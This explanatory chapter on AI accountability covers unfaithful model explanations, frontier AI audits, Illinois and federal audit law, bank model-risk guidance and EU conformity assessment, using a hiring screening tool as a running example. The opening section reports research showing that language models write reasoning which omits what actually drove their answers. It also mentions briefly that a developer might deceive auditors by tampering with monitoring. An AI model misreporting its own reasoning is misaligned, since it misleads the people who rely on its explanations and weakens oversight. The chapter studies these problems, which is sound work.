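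### Language models in late 2026

Language models will explain their decisions when asked, and many also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a report that copies it may give readers a false explanation.

A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, then asked new ones. The models became more likely to choose A, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models, trained to reason at length, by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned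 the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with its internal activity. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school, which was not the method the researchers had found. Results from older models like this one may not hold for current ones. The tests are easy to repeat, and a vendor should run them on the version it sells.

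Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity cannot yet fill the gap. In 2025 *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of Anthropic's interpretability team, stated that "nobody really knows" how modern language models work internally. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now judges methods by how well they do on measurable tasks related to the safety of today's models. A vendor could therefore cite such a tool's output as supporting evidence, along with its known error rate, but should not rely on it alone to explain a rejection.

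The vendor can say much more about how the tool behaves. Suppose the next version of the screening tool uses a language model that recommends "invite" or "reject" and writes its reasons. The analyst takes 200 applications that the model recommended inviting, adds an 18-month career gap to each, and runs them again. The model rejects 60. When the analyst reruns the original 200 unchanged, the model rejects 10, so the gap accounts for about 50 of the reversals. The written reasons mention the gap in 24 of the 60 rejections.

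The report can state from these results that adding a career gap reverses about a quarter of the tool's invitations. The written reasons omit the gap in more than half of those reversals, since at most 24 of the 50 mention it. An employer that copied these reasons into its rejection letters would often give applicants a false explanation. It could instead remove the gap from each rejected application, rerun it several times to allow for chance, and tell the applicant the results.

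## Audit reports

The vendor reports in its model card that version 2.1 passed 1,100 of the 1,500 applicants who deserved an interview. The employer can check that this number is consistent with the others on the card, but cannot see the test that produced it. An auditor can examine the test and report on it to people who don't have access to it.

An audit has five parts:

- a subject, such as version 2.1 of the tool or the vendor's testing procedures;
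- criteria, which someone fixed before the auditor began work;
- evidence that the auditor gathered or checked;
- independence from the people whose work the auditor examines;
- a signed conclusion on whether the subject meets the criteria.

People also use the word "audit" for related activities that lack some of these parts.

| Activity | What people do | How it differs from an audit |
|---|---|---|
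| Model evaluation | Measure what a model does, such as how often it agrees with recruiters | It can stop at the measurement, and developers can do it themselves |
| Red-teaming | Attack a system to find ways in which it fails | Testers search freely instead of working through criteria, and finding no fault does not show that there is none |
| Validation | Test and criticise a model, including its purpose | A validator may reject the criteria themselves |
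| Certification | Issue a certificate after an audit against a standard | The certificate records a decision and usually leaves out the evidence |

An auditor can use evaluations and red-teaming as evidence. For example, an auditor might hire red-teamers to attack the screening tool, then compare their findings with the vendor's security requirements.

Suppose the vendor pays a laboratory to test the tool, and the laboratory reports that it "performed well on fairness" without publishing its criteria. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether any tool would have failed. The payment itself does not rule out an audit, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. If the laboratory and the vendor agreed on criteria beforehand but kept them private, the report is an audit for the vendor but only an endorsement for the employer.

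An outside reviewer may also have good access but no standard to apply, as in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits of a frontier developer, because its definition of an audit includes checking a company's claims as well as its compliance with standards. A reviewer can check a specific claim, such as "we scanned 141,000 transcripts", in this way. But to check a claim that the risk is "very low", the reviewer first has to decide what "very low" means, and another reviewer might decide differently. The resulting judgment is closer to an expert opinion than to an audit, although it may be more useful than an audit against trivial criteria.

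### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander et al., 2023) distinguishes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the organisation that develops a model, including its procedures and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model itself before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model and its effects on people over time.

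For the screening tool, a governance auditor might check that the vendor requires a signed test report before every release, and a model auditor might repeat the test of version 2.1. An application auditor would look at the employer's threshold, its recruiters and its applicants. If the employer used the tool to hire warehouse staff, the vendor could still pass the governance and model audits, and only the application audit would reveal the misuse. But the application audit would not show whether the vendor will test version 2.2 properly.

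An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is based on a governance audit, while New York City's bias audits are narrow application audits. Mökander and colleagues argue that no single kind of audit is enough and that the results of each should inform the others.

Brundage and colleagues go further for frontier developers and want auditors to assess the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part correctly but misjudges the overall risk. An auditor might approve a company's best-known product while its staff use a riskier model internally, or approve a configuration that the company changes a week later. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the model's parameters exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without its safeguards.

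Auditing a whole organisation costs far more than auditing one product, and a small vendor with a single tool has less need of a full audit. Every audit report should name the parts of the organisation that the auditor did not examine.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, sets out a procedure for a company's internal auditors. The auditors work alongside a project and finish before release, while the company can still change or cancel the product.

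| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the planned use with the company's principles and consider who could suffer | Ethical review of the use, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and interview them | Stakeholder map, interview records, first analysis of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Gather the project's records and note what is missing | Audit checklist, model cards, datasheets |
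| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways identified earlier | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on changes | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report |
| After the audit | Decide whether to release, then track the agreed changes | Record of the decision and of progress |

The analysis of possible failures comes from engineering, where it is called failure modes and effects analysis. It resembles the list of hazards in a risk assessment but goes through the system part by part. One line for the screening tool might read "Software misreads employment dates; applicant appears to have a career gap; score falls by 10 points." The auditors could then test for this failure by submitting 100 applications with dates in unusual formats.

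The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, collects a product's development records in one place. It helps outside auditors who arrive a year later, because staff wrote the records before anyone knew what would go wrong. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made during development and independent verification.

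Internal auditors usually see more than outsiders do, but they work for the company, which may keep their report private. Brundage and colleagues consider them too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. Raji and colleagues intended their procedure to complement outside audits. The vendor's managers could rely on an internal report to decide whether to fix version 2.1, but the employer would have good reason to ask for an outside audit as well.

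### The report required in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit provisions are its main difference from similar laws in California and New York (DLA Piper, 2026).

Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. From then on, the company must hire an auditor every year. Under the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor's report must include the seven items below.

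| Required item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer has "substantially complied" | This is the conclusion, and the auditor has to judge what counts as substantial |
| Material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements | A company can miss one deadline or ignore its framework entirely, and readers need to know which |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of senior staff responsible for them | Good results in one year may not last if nobody has the power to stop a release |
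| The personnel involved in the audit | Readers can look up their expertise |
| Procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts | An auditor may own shares in the company or hope to work there |
| The methodology and the nature of the information reviewed | A conclusion based on policy documents is weaker than one based on tests |
| The lead auditor's signature | One person is answerable for the result |

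The criteria are the duties in Section 10 of the act, which cover the risk framework, the transparency reports and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The act does not set how strict those thresholds must be, so a developer could choose lenient ones, follow them and receive a clean report. The duty to report serious incidents is in Section 15, so the required audit does not have to cover it.

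The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the act. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking, and can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes or copies will find it harder to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

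The developer may pay the auditor, but whether it pays and how much cannot depend on the results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one developer, how many years the firm can audit the same developer, or how soon an auditor can take a job there.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it on its website with a high-level summary, and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The two offices can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer make the same redactions for them, so officials may have trouble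 checking whether a redaction hides a bad finding.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

### Licences and standards for auditors

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not license them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would introduce federal licences for organisations that assess the largest developers. It sorts companies by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

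| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside examination | Yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework? | Is the framework adequate, and are the risks acceptable? |
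| Reports | Once a year | At least every six months |

The compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one, and its report contains the same seven items. The bill expressly gives the auditor timely access to personnel and systems, whereas the Illinois act mentions only materials. The bill would also require the developer to send federal officials an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions.

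The bill would require a licensed verifier to judge whether a developer's risk mitigation is acceptable, meaning that it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can settle that, and an ordinary auditor leaves such judgements to others. If the verifier found a deficiency, the developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

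Applicants for a licence would have to submit their proposed tests and methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The government could revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. In return, a licensed verifier would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Immunity would encourage organisations to examine the riskiest models, but it would also remove one reason to be careful, so the threat of losing a licence would have to make up for that loss.

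The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July 2026 and was still listed as pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI has announced support for parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

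State legislators have proposed other ways to supervise the people who check AI systems. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and that certified developers receive a defence against some injury claims. Virginia's HB 797 also concerned independent verification organisations. California's AB 1405 proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and a way for people to report their misconduct, though enrolling does not show that an auditor is competent.

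ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, applies to companies that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements on AI to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. Certifiers must use people who understand AI and allow enough time for each audit. Under the general rules, they cannot certify a management system that they helped to design as consultants. An employer can ask whether a vendor's certifier follows ISO/IEC 42006, because the vendor's certificate would be more trustworthy if it does.

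### Documents, interviews and direct access

A level of assurance describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. In other fields, auditors who give "limited" assurance usually report only that they found no sign of a problem. For "reasonable" assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the subject meets the criteria.

According to the vendor's model card, two recruiters judged each of the 4,000 test applications without seeing the tool's score. An auditor who read only the documents could confirm that the test plan required this and that the signed report matches the plan, but not that anyone followed it. A recruiter might mention in an interview that the score was visible on the screen. The 1,100 correct passes would then be much weaker evidence, because the recruiters may have been following the tool.

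With direct access to the model, the auditor could rescore the 4,000 applications and confirm that 1,500 of them pass, which would show that the card reports the model's output correctly. The auditor would still need interviews to learn that recruiters could see the scores, because the model gives the same output whether or not they see it.

Records of what people did can also differ from both the policy and what they remember. Suppose the employer's policy requires recruiters to reread at least 78% of rejected applications, and the recruiters say they do. The software log shows they opened only 4,000 of the 6,400 applications rejected last year, or 62.5%. The recruiters may have forgotten the busy weeks when they skipped the task.

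Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Typical access | Time and cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents and a few interviews | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
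| 2. Moderate | Some access to the model's internals, unredacted safety cases, decision records, interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything in the company | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
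| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might state that they had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The level 2 statement is stronger because it no longer depends on the company's word.

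In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 was at least very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible. They acknowledged that level 1 would not count as an audit in some other fields.

Illinois does not set an audit level. A developer could argue that documents are enough for a compliance audit, while an auditor could argue that interviews and tests are needed to find out whether staff follow the framework. The report's methodology section shows which approach the auditor took. The fines may not push companies towards deeper audits, since the maximum fine for skipping a first audit is about the price of a level 2 audit.

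### Objections to audits

Critics object that companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the auditors cannot be impartial. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Enron and Wirecard both received clean financial audits before their frauds came to light.

Audit rules in other fields often treat a firm's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and charged each the same, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its fees. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code expected only 5 to 15 providers to have its heaviest duties, so few firms that audit only frontier developers could meet that limit. A firm that also had other kinds of client could meet it more easily.

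A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a random group of industrial plants, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings rechecked by other inspectors. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging a safety framework. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the usual arrangement makes auditors less honest and that a government can change it.

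Another objection is that auditors have no settled standards to apply. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, would prefer the government to license verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, rather than write detailed technical standards into law, so that methods can change with the technology. But developers may pick the most lenient licensed verifier. The bill would allow the government to limit this by comparing verifiers' results and repeating some of their assessments.

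Few people can do the work, also. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for frontier developers and own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, but that recent employees could do specific technical work under supervision. They also recommend formal accreditation and training for academic researchers. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not have to hire a licensed verifier until a year after one with spare capacity exists. The delay prevents rushed work, but a shortage of verifiers could leave the largest developers without this scrutiny for years.

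Finally, an audit can give false comfort. Many people believe that a clean financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less. A clean Illinois report could similarly make a weak framework look safe. Auditors can reduce this risk by stating the level of assurance, what they left out and which changes would invalidate the conclusion, but this helps only people who read more than the conclusion. Even a limited audit is an improvement for an employer that would otherwise rely on a salesperson's word, but it does harm if the employer takes it as a reason to skip its own test of applicants with career gaps.

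### A qualified conclusion for the screening tool

Financial auditors have four standard conclusions. A clean or "unqualified" opinion means the accounts meet the criteria in all important respects. A "qualified" opinion makes an exception for a specific problem, and an "adverse" opinion means the problems are so widespread that the accounts as a whole fail. An auditor who could not get enough evidence to judge gives a "disclaimer". An auditor of the screening tool could use the same terms.

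| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Version 2.1, and the employer's procedures for using it on applications for office jobs |
| Criteria | (a) The results on the model card match the vendor's test. (b) Recruiters judged the test applications without seeing the scores. (c) The employer has installed the version and threshold that the vendor tested. (d) Recruiters reread at least 78% of rejected applications |
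| Evidence | New scores for all 4,000 test applications; 60 of the recruiters' original test records; interviews at both companies; the employer's software log for the past year |
| Independence | The employer chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee. The firm and its staff have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor |
| Conclusion | Qualified. Except for the shortfall under (d), the tool and the procedures met the criteria in all material respects |
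| Reason for the exception | Recruiters reread 62.5% of rejected applications while the employer used version 2.0, and it has not shown that they will reread more with version 2.1 |
| Not covered | Whether the employer's limit of 40 extra wrongful rejections is right; differences by sex, race, age or disability; other kinds of job |
| Lapses | After 12 months, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or the employer changes the threshold |
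| Signature | Lead auditor, with the date |

The exception concerns the employer's main safeguard, although a hurried manager could read the report as a pass with one minor defect. If recruiters recognise nine out of ten errors they see, rereading 62.5% of the applications would catch only about 56% of the errors. About 53 of the 120 extra wrongful rejections would remain, more than the limit of 40. If the criteria had included that limit, the auditor would have had to report a second failure and might have given an adverse opinion. It therefore helps to study the criteria before the conclusion and to ask who chose them.

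The evidence for (b) is also limited. The auditor found nothing wrong in 60 test records, which rules out an error rate above about 5% with 95% confidence, but nearly 200 of the 4,000 records could still be unsound. If that many errors would change the employer's decision, the employer should ask the auditor to check a larger sample.

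## How reviewers use the documents before deployment

The employer's manager who must decide on version 2.1 now has a model card, a risk assessment, a bias report, an explainability report and an audit report with a qualified conclusion. These documents cover different questions, and some of the evidence comes from version 2.0. In most large organisations, a reviewer reads all the documents, compares them and recommends a decision to the approver.

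### The steps of a review

A large employer may use dozens of AI systems but have only two or three people who can review them properly, so the reviewer starts by sorting the systems by risk. The OCC suggests that bank examiners look at what would happen if a system failed and how much it does without a person, rather than how advanced the technology is. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. A bank might also consider whether anyone can reverse the decision and how sensitive the data are, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The screening tool belongs in the top tier because the employer cannot undo a rejection after filling the job, while software that books meeting rooms needs only a one-page check.

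The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own risk tiers in September 2026, along with questions and documents for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

Next, the reviewer checks that the file is complete, which is mostly quick and routine. Every document should give the same version, purpose and threshold, the tests should be dated and signed, and any field marked "not applicable" should include a reason. For the screening tool, this check takes ten minutes and reveals the most serious fault in the file, which is that the bias report covers version 2.0. A reviewer should normally send an incomplete file back, because builders tend to leave more gaps when they find that reviewers will fill them.

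The reviewer then picks out the claims on which the decision depends and traces each one to a test, a record or a person. For example, the risk assessment's figure of 36 extra wrongful rejections a year is based on recruiters rereading 78% of rejected applications, but the auditor found that they had reread 62.5%. A manager who read only the risk assessment would think the tool was within its limit of 40.

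Tracing establishes that evidence exists, but someone independent also has to judge whether it is good enough. A validator might rerun the main calculation with less favourable assumptions, or test realistic applications that the developers left out. It also helps to ask whether a bad tool would have passed the same test. If the vendor had tried version 2.1 only on applicants with unbroken careers, a tool that rejected everyone with a career gap would have got the same result.

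The approver can then make one of four decisions.

| Decision | What it allows | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The planned use | The evidence covers this version and this use, and the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion |
| Approve with conditions | The planned use, once certain things have happened or for as long as they remain true | The problems are specific, and someone can check whether they have been fixed |
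| Restrict | A narrower use than the one proposed | The evidence supports only part of the plan |
| Refuse | Nothing | The risk is over the limit and no practical condition would reduce it enough, or the evidence is too weak to tell |

Approvers like conditions because they let a project go ahead, but a condition does nothing unless someone checks that it is met. In January 2012, model reviewers at the bank JPMorgan Chase approved a new way of measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which roughly halved the measured risk. The reviewers knew that staff were doing the calculation by hand in spreadsheets, and required the unit to automate it. According to the bank's own 2013 task force report, nobody checked whether it had. One spreadsheet mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look safer. The bank lost about $6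 billion on the portfolio that year. The lower risk figure had ended a breach of the unit's risk limit that might otherwise have made managers examine the portfolio more closely, although the spreadsheet did not cause the trades. Each condition therefore needs an owner, a deadline, a statement of what evidence will satisfy it, and a consequence if it is missed.

The decision record should include the reasons and any objections that the approver overruled. An investigator can then determine whether a manager knew of a problem and accepted it or never heard of it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must keep track of their key decisions on severe risks so that they can show them to the AI Office on request.

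Finally, the reviewer lists the changes that would reopen the decision. Most of these can come from the documents, such as a change in the risk assessment's figure of 890 applicants a year with career gaps. An expiry date means the decision is also reviewed after changes that nobody anticipated.

### Separating builders, risk staff and internal auditors

Banks and other large companies often divide this work into what they call three lines.

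| Line | What its people do | What they should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Builders, and managers who want the system | Develop and test it, write the model documentation, manage its risks day to day | Decide whether their own evidence is good enough |
| Risk staff and validators | Set the review method, challenge the evidence, recommend a decision | Build or repair the system, or earn a bonus when it launches |
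| Internal audit | Check that the other two groups follow the procedure and that it works | Validate individual models, or design the controls they will later examine |

A validator who rewrites the builders' weak test will be judging their own work at the next review. An internal auditor who helped choose the limit of 40 will find it awkward to report later that the limit was too high. The Google researchers' procedure for internal audits does not fit the three-line scheme neatly, because its auditors test the product themselves before release, which is a validator's job in that scheme.

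Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's chapter gives frontier developers a model for dividing responsibility for risk. A board committee or a suitable independent body provides oversight. The executives whose work creates the risks, such as the heads of research and product, own those risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management, and must not also be responsible for research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate, with outside help as appropriate. Smaller companies may assign oversight to one board member, and their boards can check the arrangements themselves periodically.

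Giving a risk team separate job titles does little good if the team cannot do its own work. Under Measure 8.2, the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a validator can only read the results of tests that the builders chose to run. The next measure gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

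The screening tool's vendor may have ten employees and no internal audit department. It could ask a developer who works on another product to validate version 2.1, and pay an outsider to examine the procedure once a year. That arrangement is weaker than having three departments, but much better than having the person who trained the model also sign its release.

### US bank guidance in 2011 and 2026

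Bank regulators have the longest record of asking for reviews like these. The OCC had guidance on examining credit scoring models by 1997. In 2011 it and the Federal Reserve issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Many companies outside banking have borrowed from it. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2.

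| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions | "Adequate", with no stated level of detail |
| Effective challenge | Critical analysis by objective, informed people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed | Much the same: expertise, independence, and enough standing to bring about change |
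| Independence of validators | Generally, people who neither developed nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Validation before first use | Expected. If data are too scarce, the bank records this and adds other controls | General practice, with exceptions such as "an urgent business need" |
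| Later reviews | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use require |
| Vendor models | The bank applies the same principles, obtains evidence of development and testing from the vendor, and plans for losing the product | The same principles still apply, and the bank or an outsider validates the product even if the vendor withholds its code, data or method |
| Legal force | Guidance that examiners treated as binding | Not enforceable |

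Effective challenge has survived almost unchanged, and it is the most useful idea in either text. A challenger may lack any of its elements. For example, a validator may understand the screening tool and have no stake in it, but if the approver can ignore the validator's objections without giving a reason, the validator lacks the influence that effective challenge requires.

The old documentation standard also served as a practical test. A reviewer can give the file to a competent colleague who has never seen the tool and ask how the tool would treat an applicant with a two-year career gap. If the colleague cannot answer, the file is not detailed enough. The new guidance has only two sentences on documentation, about its general benefits, so a bank that wants such a test now has to write its own.

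The wider exception for using a model before validation worries me less for what it permits than for who gets to invoke it.

A validator can check whether data are scarce, but "an urgent business need" is usually a claim by the people who want the model. The agencies ask a bank in this position to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people those limitations affect, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. An employer that adopted the same exception should add an end date. For example, with 2,000 applications due next week, it might let an unvalidated tool sort them for 30 days while recruiters still read every application.

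The change in legal force may matter more than any change in wording. Examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it were law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and many in the industry thought it too prescriptive. The agencies now state that failing to follow the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law resulting from poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. There is a good case for this, since a small bank gains little from an elaborate yearly review of a minor forecasting model. However, a validator arguing with a sales department can no longer say that the examiner will insist on following the guidance.

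Anyone who adapts the method for hiring needs a different definition of risk, because SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Under that definition, rejecting the 120 applicants with career gaps is a risk only to the extent that it costs the employer money.

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. It covers a conventional credit scoring model but not a chatbot that answers mortgage questions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, says the agencies plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments and does not set rules.

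In November the OCC published its framework for examiners, which mainly covers systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests that before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document what a system is and is not for, which data it can access, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may also require approval at several points in the system's life. Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

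The two texts also differ in scope. SR 26-2 does not count software as a model if it follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The OCC's example of a risky system is a rules-based agent that can start transactions, which a bank would miss if it reviewed only what SR 26-2 calls a model.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

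| Type of system | Who examines it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems among the listed uses, such as face recognition | The provider may do it after fully applying harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

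The screening tool's vendor therefore examines its own product. It must verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, check its technical file against the rules for high-risk systems, and verify that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. The Act does not require the vendor to assign these checks to staff who did not build the tool, although doing so would be sensible.

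A notified body has access to much more information than an employer does. It examines the quality management system and the technical file, can obtain the training and test data, and can demand further tests or run its own. If it has exhausted other ways of checking and they prove insufficient, it can also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. It must give reasons if it refuses a certificate. Certificates for the listed uses last up to four years, and the provider needs the body's approval for changes that could affect compliance.

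Only one harmonised standard was available by October 2026, so some makers of face recognition systems may have to use a notified body when the rules start in December 2027.

The CE mark on a hiring tool means the vendor has made a legally binding declaration that the tool complies. An employer can rely on this more than on a salesperson's word, because a false declaration can bring a fine. But the declaration covers only the product, not how a particular employer uses it.

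### The decision on the screening tool

The employer would approve version 2.1 based on the risk assessment alone, because the estimate of 36 extra wrongful rejections a year is below the limit of 40. But at the rate at which recruiters actually reread applications, the tool would cause about 53.

The bias report raises a harder problem. Under version 2.0, women in group B had an impact ratio of 0.61, which is below 0.80. Version 2.1 would almost certainly fall below 0.80 too, because it moved so few of the vendor's test applicants across the threshold.

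The approver could therefore make a ratio of 0.80 a condition of approval, but this would in effect refuse the tool while appearing to approve it. If the approver refuses the new version and does nothing else, the employer will keep using version 2.0, which has the known problem.

A better decision is to approve version 2.1 for a narrower use, with conditions, and to restrict version 2.0 to the same use until the change.

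| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Version 2.1 may invite applicants for office jobs who score 60 or above. It may not reject anyone. A recruiter who cannot see the score reads every other application and decides |
| Reasons | Low ratio for women in B under version 2.0; no bias test of version 2.1; too few rejected applications reread |
| Before first use | The vendor scores the old applications with version 2.1, and the employer calculates the ratios. If the ratio for women in B is below 0.61, the approval lapses |
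| Every month | The head of recruitment shows from the software log that recruiters read every application below 60. If they did not, the employer stops using the tool |
| Every three months | An analyst calculates the ratios for the tool's selections and for the final invitations, and recruiters' catch rates for applicants with and without career gaps |
| To lift the restriction | A ratio of at least 0.80 for women in B on a retrained version, and no more than 40 extra wrongful rejections at the measured catch rates |
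| Objection overruled | The bias analyst advised against any use until version 2.1 had passed the test |
| Reopen if | The vendor changes the model; the employer changes the threshold or the type of job; more than 890 applicants a year have gaps; several similar complaints arrive |
| Expires | After six months |
| Signature | A named director who does not manage recruitment |

Recruiters would have to read about 2,400 more applications a year, or 46 a week. At four minutes each, that takes three hours a week. If they recognise nine out of ten errors, the extra wrongful rejections fall from 120 to 12.

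The restriction also leaves more room for error, which is useful if recruiters are as biased against career gaps as the tool is. If recruiters reread only 78% of rejected applications, they have to recognise at least 87% of the errors about people with career gaps to keep the employer within its limit, assuming that they recognise 90% of the errors about other applicants. If they reread all rejected applications, 76% is enough.

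The bias analyst has a serious objection. Men in A would still get automatic invitations more often than women in B, who would depend more on a recruiter's judgement, and that difference could still be unlawful. The approver answers that nobody loses an interview because of a score alone, and that the employer will measure the final invitations. Another approver could reasonably side with the analyst. Under the restriction, recruiters avoid reading only the 3,600 or so applications that pass, which saves them less than five hours a week, and an employer might decide that the saving is not worth the legal risk.

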